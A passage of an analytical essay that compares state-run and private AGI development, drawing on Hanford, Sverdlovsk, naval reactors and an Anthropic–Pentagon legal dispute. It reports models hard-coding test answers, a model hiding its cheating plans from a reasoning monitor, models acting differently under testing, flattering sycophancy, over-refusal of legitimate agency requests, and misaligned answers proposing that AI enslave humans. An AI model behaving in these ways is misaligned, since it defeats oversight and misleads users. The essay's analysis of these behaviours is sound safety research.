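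Private contractors ran both plants, so state ownership mainly kept out regulators rather than companies. The Energy Department argued that atomic energy law exempted its weapons plants from hazardous-waste rules, until a federal court disagreed in 1984. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that states still could not fine federal plants for past violations of those rules, but Congress changed the law later that year. Konisky and Teodoro describe the same problem, but it is much less extreme in their data.

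In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent but purely advisory body, to oversee the nuclear weapons complex. Its job is to protect public health and safety, and a legal memo from the board shows that its lawyers were still debating in 2018 or later whether the plants' own workers counted as part of the public. In 2018 the Energy Department tried to weaken this oversight with an order restricting the board's access to staff and documents, but Congress strengthened the board's right to information the following year. But Congress had created the board more than 40 years after Hanford opened, when much of the damage was already done.

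### Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military biology plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They had a strong reason to lie, because the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons and the plant was breaking it. The KGB took hospital records, but two local pathologists hid some of their notes and tissue samples.

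In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the story about the meat to American scientists. Matthew Meselson, a leading expert on biological weapons, found it plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. Meselson then went to Russia with a team of researchers, who worked out where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, which meat could not explain.

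Sverdlovsk is better evidence about secrecy in a dictatorship than about state ownership generally. An American project would have to deal with Congress, courts and a free press, even if they learned of an accident late. But nobody could have reported the Sverdlovsk leak without also revealing the weapons programme, and a secret project in any country could face the same problem. If an American AGI system built for military hacking escaped and damaged hospitals, officials would have a similar reason to blame ordinary criminals. The researchers best placed to stop the system would then be looking for human hackers instead.

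### Naval Reactors

The strongest evidence on the other side is the record of Naval Reactors, the government office that designs and oversees the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. Much of its work is secret, and it largely regulates itself. The office has overseen thousands of reactor-years of operation since the submarine *Nautilus* first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955. It reports that it has never had a reactor accident, or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. Two American nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s, but investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss.

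Most of this record comes from the programme itself. But a serious accident would have been hard to hide for 70 years, since it would have killed or injured sailors and contaminated foreign ports. The Soviet navy had such accidents. A reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its cooling in 1961, and eight of the crew died of radiation sickness within weeks. An explosion during another submarine's refuelling killed ten people in 1985. Both navies were state-owned and worked in secret, so neither ownership nor secrecy can explain the difference in their safety records.

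Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the American naval reactor programme for more than 30 years. He chose cautious designs and interviewed the officers who would operate the reactors. His representatives at shipyards reported directly to him, and he expected people to report small problems before they became large ones. He also tested designs before relying on them. In 1953, a full-size prototype of the *Nautilus* reactor in the Idaho desert ran long enough in one run to have taken a submarine across the Atlantic.

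The programme's structure also helped. Its director works for both the Navy and the Energy Department, which makes it harder for either to overrule safety decisions. The Navy tried to force Rickover into retirement in the early 1950s, but his supporters in Congress stopped it. Since 1982 directors have served eight-year terms, longer than most officials who might want to pressure them stay in their posts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its expert advisers review new reactor designs, although the Navy does not need their permission.

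The Navy also had good reason to want all this. A reactor failure could kill the crew and disable a valuable ship, so military success and safety mostly required the same things in this case.

### What carries over to AGI

The two ownership studies can't be used to estimate the size of the effect for AGI, because they cover ordinary plants whose violations appear in government records, and nobody has comparable data on secret projects. The cost mechanism Konisky and Teodoro describe would also be weaker. A town may struggle to pay for a filter, but a national AGI project could probably afford any safety measure that money could buy, though it might refuse to accept delays. The enforcement mechanism would probably be stronger than in the data, since a regulator that hesitates to fine a public hospital would hesitate much more before stopping the government's most important military project.

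The historical cases are not a fair sample. People write about Hanford and Sverdlovsk because the truth came out. There may also be careful programmes that remain secret, and accidents that officials are still hiding. Private companies conceal dangers too. Boeing employees misled American regulators about software on the 737 MAX, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The difference is that regulators around the world could ground the aircraft, and did so within days of the second crash in March 2019.

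People at the weapons plants and at Sverdlovsk understood the danger fairly well. Hanford's managers knew that radioactive iodine was harmful and could measure it. Soviet scientists knew what anthrax did. Their governments failed because they took risks with other people's lives and then hid them. A state AGI project could fail in the same way, but it could also fail without deceiving anyone, because its researchers misread a model that nobody yet knows how to check reliably. Secrecy does more harm when the people in charge don't know what to look for, since an outsider with a different method might find what they missed.

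Outsiders could also reconstruct the older accidents long afterwards. The public learned of Hanford's iodine release after 37 years and of the true cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths after 13. Those delays were terrible for the victims, but the accidents had ended and both societies could still investigate them. After a loss of control of an AGI, people might no longer be able to correct anything.

An AGI project could copy much from Naval Reactors, including a director with a long fixed term, inspectors who report straight to the top, and outside experts who review each design. The testing would be harder to copy, because a capable model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a reactor works the same way at a test site in Idaho as it does at sea. Rickover could also refuse to approve a reactor until he was satisfied, because the Navy had other submarines and could wait. The head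 of an AGI project could do the same only if the government believed that a delay was acceptable.

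## Commercial and military priorities

Rickover could refuse to approve a reactor partly because the Navy did not want one that might kill its crew. Alignment researchers' influence also depends on their employer's aims. Companies mainly want revenue, and militaries mainly want an advantage over their enemies. Both need AI systems that work, so neither opposes alignment itself, but both have reasons to start using a model before researchers have finished checking it.

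### What companies gain from speed and silence

Anthropic earned $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47 percent more than in the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A year earlier it earned $1.4 billion, and much of the money now comes from customers who use its Claude models to write software (HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*). When sales grow this fast, launching a better model a month sooner is worth a lot of money. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei has admitted it is difficult to balance safety with profits.

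Safety tests come near the end of development, so shortening them is an obvious way to save time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its launch, but sometimes only days for OpenAI's newest models. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. *The Washington Post* had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into a single week to meet a launch date. One employee said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

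Both reports rely largely on unnamed insiders. OpenAI responded that the GPT-4o launch was stressful but that it had not cut corners, and that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Automation probably does speed up existing tests, but it helps less with finding faults that nobody has thought of.

Customers also pay for autonomy, so a coding agent that works for hours without asking questions is worth more than one that stops for approval at every step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has offered a setting called "dangerously skip permissions" that lets it run commands without asking. Developers train such agents by rewarding a model when its code passes automatic tests, since nobody could read every line. Some models have learned to pass the tests without solving the problem. For example, a model asked for a program that sorts lists might write one that recognises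 the three lists in the test and returns their sorted versions. Anthropic reported this kind of fault in Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

A company may also profit from hiding a fault. In March 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed private data from up to 500,000 accounts. It saw no sign of misuse and did not tell the public. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October, along with a memo in which Google's staff warned that disclosure would probably bring "immediate regulatory interest". An AI developer that found signs of deception in its best-selling model would have at least as strong a reason to hide them.

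### When customers and courts reward reliability

Defenders of private development reply that unreliable products lose money, and they have some good examples. Programmers noticed when models cheated on tests, and in May 2025 Anthropic advertised that its Claude 4 models were 65 percent less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take such shortcuts.

Customers are a less dependable guide when they like a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but trial users liked it, so OpenAI released it. The model flattered people and encouraged their impulsive decisions, and the users' ratings had helped to cause this. After widespread complaints, OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

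Lawsuits can also punish companies for rushed launches. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI. He had discussed suicide with GPT-4o before his death, and his parents alleged, among other things, that the company had cut short the model's safety tests. OpenAI denies responsibility. It introduced parental controls that September, probably partly because of the case.

These pressures push developers to fix faults that users or victims can see, which may leave other faults in place. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model that wrote out its reasoning, including its plans to cheat on coding tasks. When they penalised it for writing such plans, it learned to hide its intentions and still cheated often. A company that trained away the visible signs of misbehaviour in this way might satisfy its customers but make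 its alignment researchers' work harder.

### Anthropic's share sale

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to list on the stock market. It sold shares at $83, and they ended the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The listing and a private sale to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others together raised more than $107 billion.

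Anthropic's new shareholders cannot force faster launches by voting, because the seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake, also chooses four of the seven directors. But investors can influence Anthropic through its share price, because it needs their money. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Amodei hopes to borrow as well (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026)), and lenders who doubted that the next model would arrive on time could charge higher interest.

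Anthropic could probably afford to delay a model for several months in 2027, because only $69.8 billion of those commitments falls due within a year and it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the sale. Its employees might object to a delay more than its finance staff would, because most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days before selling most of their shares. A researcher who asked in January to postpone a launch could lower the value of shares she could not yet sell.

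Listing also makes some secrets riskier to keep. A listed company must report to investors every quarter, and investors can sue if it misleads them about something important to its value. Anthropic's prospectus warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, and mentioned catastrophic and existential risks, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). General warnings like these are easy to make and help protect a company in court.

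But shareholders can sue a company for describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Shareholders accused Google's parent company, Alphabet, of doing this after the discovery of the Google+ flaw. An appeals court let their main claims proceed in 2021, and Alphabet agreed to a $350 million settlement in 2024, six years after Google had found the flaw. The risk of such lawsuits gives a listed AI developer a reason to disclose serious faults, though mainly ones that affect its value. A dangerous fault in an experimental model with no customers might not affect that value.

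Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest as well as profit. Delaware law lets shareholders sue if they think the directors have failed to do this. In an unlisted company they need 2 percent of the shares, which for Anthropic would be worth about $22 billion at the offer price, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough. Many more investors could now bring such a case, though it would be hard to win because the law gives directors wide discretion.

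### What a military wants

Pete Hegseth runs the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. He wrote in an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He did not define alignment and might have meant agreement between offices, although the more natural reading is the behaviour of AI systems.

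The memo applies this preference to testing. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. He listed testing and certification among the policies that can delay new systems, and set up a board to waive requirements not set by law. Thirty days is half the time testers reportedly needed to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities. The developer would already have done its own tests, but the military may use a model in ways the developer never tested. In 2025 Hegseth had also cut the office that independently tests the military's weapons from 94 people to about 45.

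He ordered officials to measure how fast they deployed AI, how much people used it and how it affected missions, and said these measures would largely decide which projects got money. Serious failures would presumably show up in mission results. But a manager who spent two months investigating a model's odd behaviour would look slow.

A military also wants AI that can attack, and training for attack might affect the rest of a model's behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers proposed that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security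 class. If this finding holds for much stronger models, a military developer might avoid the problem by making clear in the training data that an attack is authorised. Companies have a similar problem, since they train models to find security flaws for defenders.

The military has its own reasons to want reliable systems. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, working largely automatically, shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires that autonomous weapons be tested realistically and that they allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

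A military owner might not want a single national project. Hegseth favored competition between small teams over central planning and wanted to keep using private companies' models and capital.

### The dispute over Claude

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model.

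That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each. He thought AI could combine location records, browsing histories and other data that the government can legally buy into a full picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. He did not object to fully autonomous weapons in principle, but said current models were not reliable enough for them.

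The Pentagon's main reason was that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, within the law, just as a missile manufacturer does not approve targets. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If that is accurate, a commander would understandably object. The Pentagon also worried about depending on a supplier that might change its product. It could point to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where a commercial version of Claude had refused some legitimate requests in 2025, although Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix this.

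The dispute then moved quickly:

- **24 February 2026.** Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.
- **26 February.** Amodei refused publicly. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.
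- **27 February.** More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.
- **4 March.** Anthropic received formal notice of the label. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."
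- **9 March.** Anthropic sued in California and Washington, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

The government's conduct made its security argument harder to believe. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Mythos. News reports said the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos.

### Two rulings

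The courts reached opposite results. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second court distinguished its case from the first because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently, and that it did not reject the first court's reasoning.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
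| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" who might sabotage a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate it |
| The Pentagon's motive | Mainly retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Skipped procedures | Unlawful | A harmless error |
| Practical effect | Blocks the wider ban | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts |

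Judge Lin found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". A central claim in the government's original case was that Anthropic could remotely switch off a deployed model. By the time she ruled, the government's lawyers had conceded that it could not, and argued instead that it might supply a sabotaged update.

The appeals court accepted a version of that fear. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a later version would refuse a military task. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals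 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The ruling gives developers who want defence contracts a reason to train their models to refuse fewer requests. Doing so would remove a safeguard against misuse by the people giving the orders, though it would not necessarily make the models less aligned.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, other agencies may use Claude, but the Pentagon can keep it out of its own work. A government lawyer had said the Pentagon would finish removing it by 30 September (Outlook Business, *Anthropic Wins Court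 Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*).

### The June export order

While both cases were under way, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic for nearly the opposite reason to the Pentagon, which had objected that Claude would do too little. The Commerce order, dated 12 June, barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and led Anthropic to disable both models for everyone. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the order followed concerns about the models' security capabilities, presumably meaning their ability to find and exploit flaws in software.

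The restriction lasted 18 days. On 30 June Anthropic announced, in a message quoted by Willison (2026), that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. The message did not include the department's reasons.

Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted the law to set out a process with clear rules, based on technical facts. The order's terms support that complaint. If Anthropic had been able to check users' citizenship, an American criminal could have kept using Mythos 5 while a British safety researcher lost access. Restricting access by citizenship makes some sense as protection against foreign spies and hackers, but it would not address a hidden fault in the model, which would be just as dangerous with American users.

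The order is also a precedent for other developers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises them to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order without cutting off its American customers, so the government might be more willing to issue one.

### Limits on use and neglect of alignment

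The Pentagon dispute is limited evidence that a military owner would neglect alignment. If Claude refused an order because Anthropic had trained it to, the alignment work would have succeeded. The Pentagon objected that such a model would be reliable for Anthropic but not for the Pentagon. A government that trained its own models would not have this problem, and would have good reason to fund research that made them follow orders.

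The government used arguments that alignment researchers would recognise. Michael warned that Claude was a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". At the appeals court hearing, Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models, which the Pentagon still wanted to use. If hidden faults had been the government's main concern, it would have had to be equally cautious with every supplier.

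Anthropic's two prohibitions also relate to alignment differently. The ban on surveillance concerns power, since a perfectly aligned model would be better at spying on Americans. The ban on autonomous weapons concerns reliability, and with it Anthropic was warning its customer about alignment. Amodei says he offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable and that it did not accept. That counts against the Pentagon, although it is his account of the negotiation. If Anthropic had agreed to all lawful uses, the military would still not have been obliged to put Claude in autonomous weapons, and its own testers might have advised against it. Hegseth's memo is better evidence of neglect, because in it he told his staff to treat delay as the greater risk.

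### How independent a private company is

The case is stronger evidence that a government can coerce a developer it does not own. The $200 million agreement gave the government little leverage, because it was worth only slightly more than a day of Anthropic's revenue, which averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter. The ban on dealing with military contractors put far more revenue at risk, because those contractors include many of the country's largest companies. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The export order had a broader effect, because it took two models away from every customer at once.

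Even so, Anthropic kept both prohibitions, and eight months later investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The company's half of what Bostrom calls the dual veto therefore held, but it did more to protect Anthropic's model than to constrain the Pentagon. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Amodei, speaking as a rival, told his staff that OpenAI's promised safeguards were "safety theater", but he could do nothing about them. Having several developers makes it easier for one to refuse, but also makes it easier for the government to replace the one that does.

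Private ownership still made a practical difference. Anthropic could sue, and the case produced a 59-page public order describing the contract terms, the emails and the weakness of the government's reasons. Engineers in a state project who objected to the same uses could resign or complain internally, but they would have no product to withhold and probably no grounds to sue.

The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have narrowed this difference most. It had apparently dropped the idea by 27 February, according to Lawfare, so no court decided whether the Act can force a company to supply a model on the government's terms. It is also unclear whether officials could use the Act to make a company retrain a model that refuses their requests. If they could, they would control what the company trains without owning any shares in it.

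## Researchers, computing power and models for alignment work

Careful alignment work requires skilled researchers, chips for their experiments and strong models to study. Moving AGI development from companies to the state would affect all three, mostly through secrecy rules about who may join the project and what they may publish.

### Who could get a clearance

Much of the American AI workforce comes from abroad. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 70 percent of a sample of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, most commonly from China. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 researchers Meta named when it presented its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and that seven came from China.

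These figures describe origin, and many immigrants have since become American citizens. The closest figure on citizenship comes from Lawfare, which reports that non-citizens earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields.

A 1995 presidential order normally reserves security clearances for American citizens. An agency can give a foreigner with special expertise limited access to a particular programme, but only to information that the government would release to that person's country. A Chinese citizen who wanted to work on AGI would therefore probably get no classified information.

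Any estimate of how many people a classified project would exclude is partly guesswork. Suppose that between 55 and 70 percent of frontier researchers come from abroad, which fits CSET's sample and what the Harrises heard about the leading laboratories. If between a third and two-thirds of them are not yet citizens, the project would lose between 18 and 47 percent of the field. The higher figures are quite possible, because immigrants normally need a green card for five years before they can naturalise, and people from India and China often wait years for one. Officials would also turn down some citizens with close family in China.

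The government could waive its own rule. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project in December 1942. But the project also admitted Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, and officials who know that history may be reluctant to grant waivers.

Eligible researchers would have to wait. They cannot apply for a clearance themselves, so an agency or approved contractor has to sponsor them, as USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* points out. ClearanceJobs gives these average times for the staff of defence contractors in 2026:

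| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigating the applicant | 59 days | 97 days |
| Deciding | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

At that rate, a researcher whose case began on 1 January 2027 would get a Top Secret clearance around 1 September.

Some people would wait less, because about 80 percent of the workers the government vets can start on a preliminary decision while the full investigation continues, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. But that figure covers all kinds of government work, and officials might hesitate to give someone access to an AGI's weights before the full investigation is finished. The Council also reports that investigations for the most sensitive posts now take 60 days, down from 157. This counts only the fastest 90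 percent of cases, however, and a researcher with relatives and former colleagues in several countries would probably be among the slowest.

All these figures are approximate. Congress's auditors found in December 2025 that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers.

### Who would join and who would leave

Nobody appears to have surveyed alignment researchers on whether they would work on a classified national project. Some prominent ones have taken government jobs. In 2024 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for its British counterpart. Both institutes tested models built by others and published much of their work, so these moves are weak evidence of whether researchers would join a secret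 project to build AGI.

Military work has driven some AI staff away. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract. Most of those who signed stayed, so a state project might also keep most of its staff.

Alignment researchers who leave one private company can continue their work at another. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024 because, he said, safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Within two weeks he joined Anthropic and continued the same research. Under a single national project, he would have had to choose between staying and giving up work on frontier models. Managers would also have less reason to listen to researchers who could not take their work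 elsewhere.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before he resigned from Anthropic, wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" (WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026)). He objected to racing, not to private ownership. A state project that slowed development might attract people like him, but one that existed to beat China probably wouldn't.

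Supporters of a merger can reply that it would bring together people who now work separately. To use invented numbers, suppose five companies each employ 60 alignment researchers. If a merged project excluded 35 percent of the 300 and 10 percent of the rest refused to join, about 175 would remain. That is fewer in total, but all 175 would work on aligning one frontier model, instead of 60 on each of five.

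The 175 people working on one model would do better than the five separate teams if those teams mostly rediscover the same faults. But losing 125 people and four independent research programmes would be more serious if the teams are trying different methods and nobody yet knows which will work.

Companies can also move people into safety work without a merger. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to alignment, security and monitoring. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the earlier pauses, which followed break-ins. However, Anthropic can move those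 employees back at any time.

### How much computing power safety gets

Alignment experiments use the same chips that companies need to train models and run them for customers. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to do the work.

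OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never provided the 20 percent and had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. A *New Yorker* investigation put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI told American senators in 2024 that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, although it had announced the promise and the team together.

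OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research was vague from the start. Quartz reported that, according to one person, OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. The promise also applied only to the chips OpenAI had secured by 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the company's computing power grew about 17-fold during 2024 and 2025. If OpenAI had given safety research a fifth of its computing power at the end of 2023 and never increased that amount, the share would have fallen to about 1.2 percent two years later. The calculation is rough because OpenAI may also have counted chips that had not yet arrived.

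*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, proposes that developers report how they divide their computing power. Anthropic has started to publish its own figure, and estimated that safety took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). The estimate covers a single week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. OpenAI and Google do not seem to have published comparable figures.

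Safety's share of all Anthropic's chips would be smaller, because many of them serve customers. OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic did the same, safety would get about 3 percent of the total. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s, a widely used AI chip, at the end of 2025, so 3 percent would be about 36,000. That is a small share for a company that says it exists to make AI safe, but probably more chips than any university has.

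### Fixing the share by law

Congress could require a national project to reserve a fixed share of its computing power for alignment and let an inspector read the usage records. The Human Genome Project is a rough precedent. Its American leaders first set aside about 3 percent of the budget to study the ethical, legal and social effects of their work, and in 1993 Congress required at least 5 percent. The rule lasted, but it was fairly easy to keep because the sequencing continued regardless of what the ethicists found.

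A quota for alignment would be harder to enforce. Every chip that alignment researchers used would be unavailable for training the next model, so managers would be tempted to relabel other work as alignment. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, and a manager could count all of it as alignment. A stricter definition might leave out valuable research that nobody had thought of when Congress wrote the law. A project could also meet a 20 percent quota over a whole year but refuse chips in the month before it started using a new model, when researchers needed them most.

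The administration might also ignore the law. In 2025, Congress's auditors found several times that the Trump administration had illegally withheld money Congress had told it to spend. If this happened in a classified project, few people outside it would know.

A licensing law could impose the same quota on private companies, which would have the same temptation to relabel their work. But a regulator could probably enforce the quota more easily against them than against another part of the government, as with the polluting plants that Konisky and Teodoro studied. A fixed share therefore does not require state control. The advantage of state control would be that the government could buy more chips for alignment even if they would never earn money.

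### What outside researchers can study now

Most outside researchers use strong models as ordinary customers do, by paying to send them questions. They see the answers but not the weights, and the company can end their access. Researchers who want to retrain a model or study its internal workings usually download one with public weights, which is generally weaker than the best closed models. A few people get deeper access through company fellowships or as embedded evaluators.

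Companies have also paid for some independent research. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with several philanthropists, created a fund of more than $10 million to support such work (OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023)). Anthropic alone now takes in that much in about 80 minutes, at its third-quarter rate.

Preference training shows what publication can do. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Leike and Amodei, published the method together in 2017. A person sees two attempts by a model at a task and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices by scoring each attempt. If attempts A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so an attempt that scores one point higher is predicted to be preferred about 73 percent of the time. Developers then train the main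 model to get high scores. In the original paper, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, although it would have been hard to write a formula for a good backflip.

OpenAI later used the method for ChatGPT and Anthropic used it for Claude. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, and the open Tülu 3 project used roughly 300,000 pairs. In 2023 a group at Stanford University published a simpler version that needs no separate scoring model, and many developers adopted it. A team inside one secret project might have found the same improvement, but far fewer people would have been looking for it.

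Publication also had a drawback. Preference training made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, which arguably intensified the race that many alignment researchers now want to slow. A government would therefore have a reason to keep alignment methods secret, since the same method may help a rival build a better product. Preference training can also teach a model to flatter people, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

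### What classification would stop

If the government classified the strongest models, only researchers with clearances could query them, and they could not publish what they found. Foreign collaborators and most doctoral students would lose access. The government might release older or weaker models, but outsiders studying those would miss the faults that appear only in more capable systems.

Classification could also reach researchers who had never worked for the project. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even outside the government. If Congress did the same for AGI training methods, a university group might be unable to publish an alignment method, because most alignment methods are also training methods. Nobody in the administration appears to have proposed this.

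Inside the project, though, researchers could share everything. At present, a company that discovers that a certain kind of training makes its models deceptive may keep quiet, because the finding would reveal how it trains them. Its rivals may then make the same mistake. A merged project would need to find the fault only once, as long as officials did not bar teams from sharing their work with each other.

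Private research is also becoming more closed. Mathur reports that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into highly restricted computing environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. This may be necessary for security, but it makes conditions at a private company more like those of a classified project.

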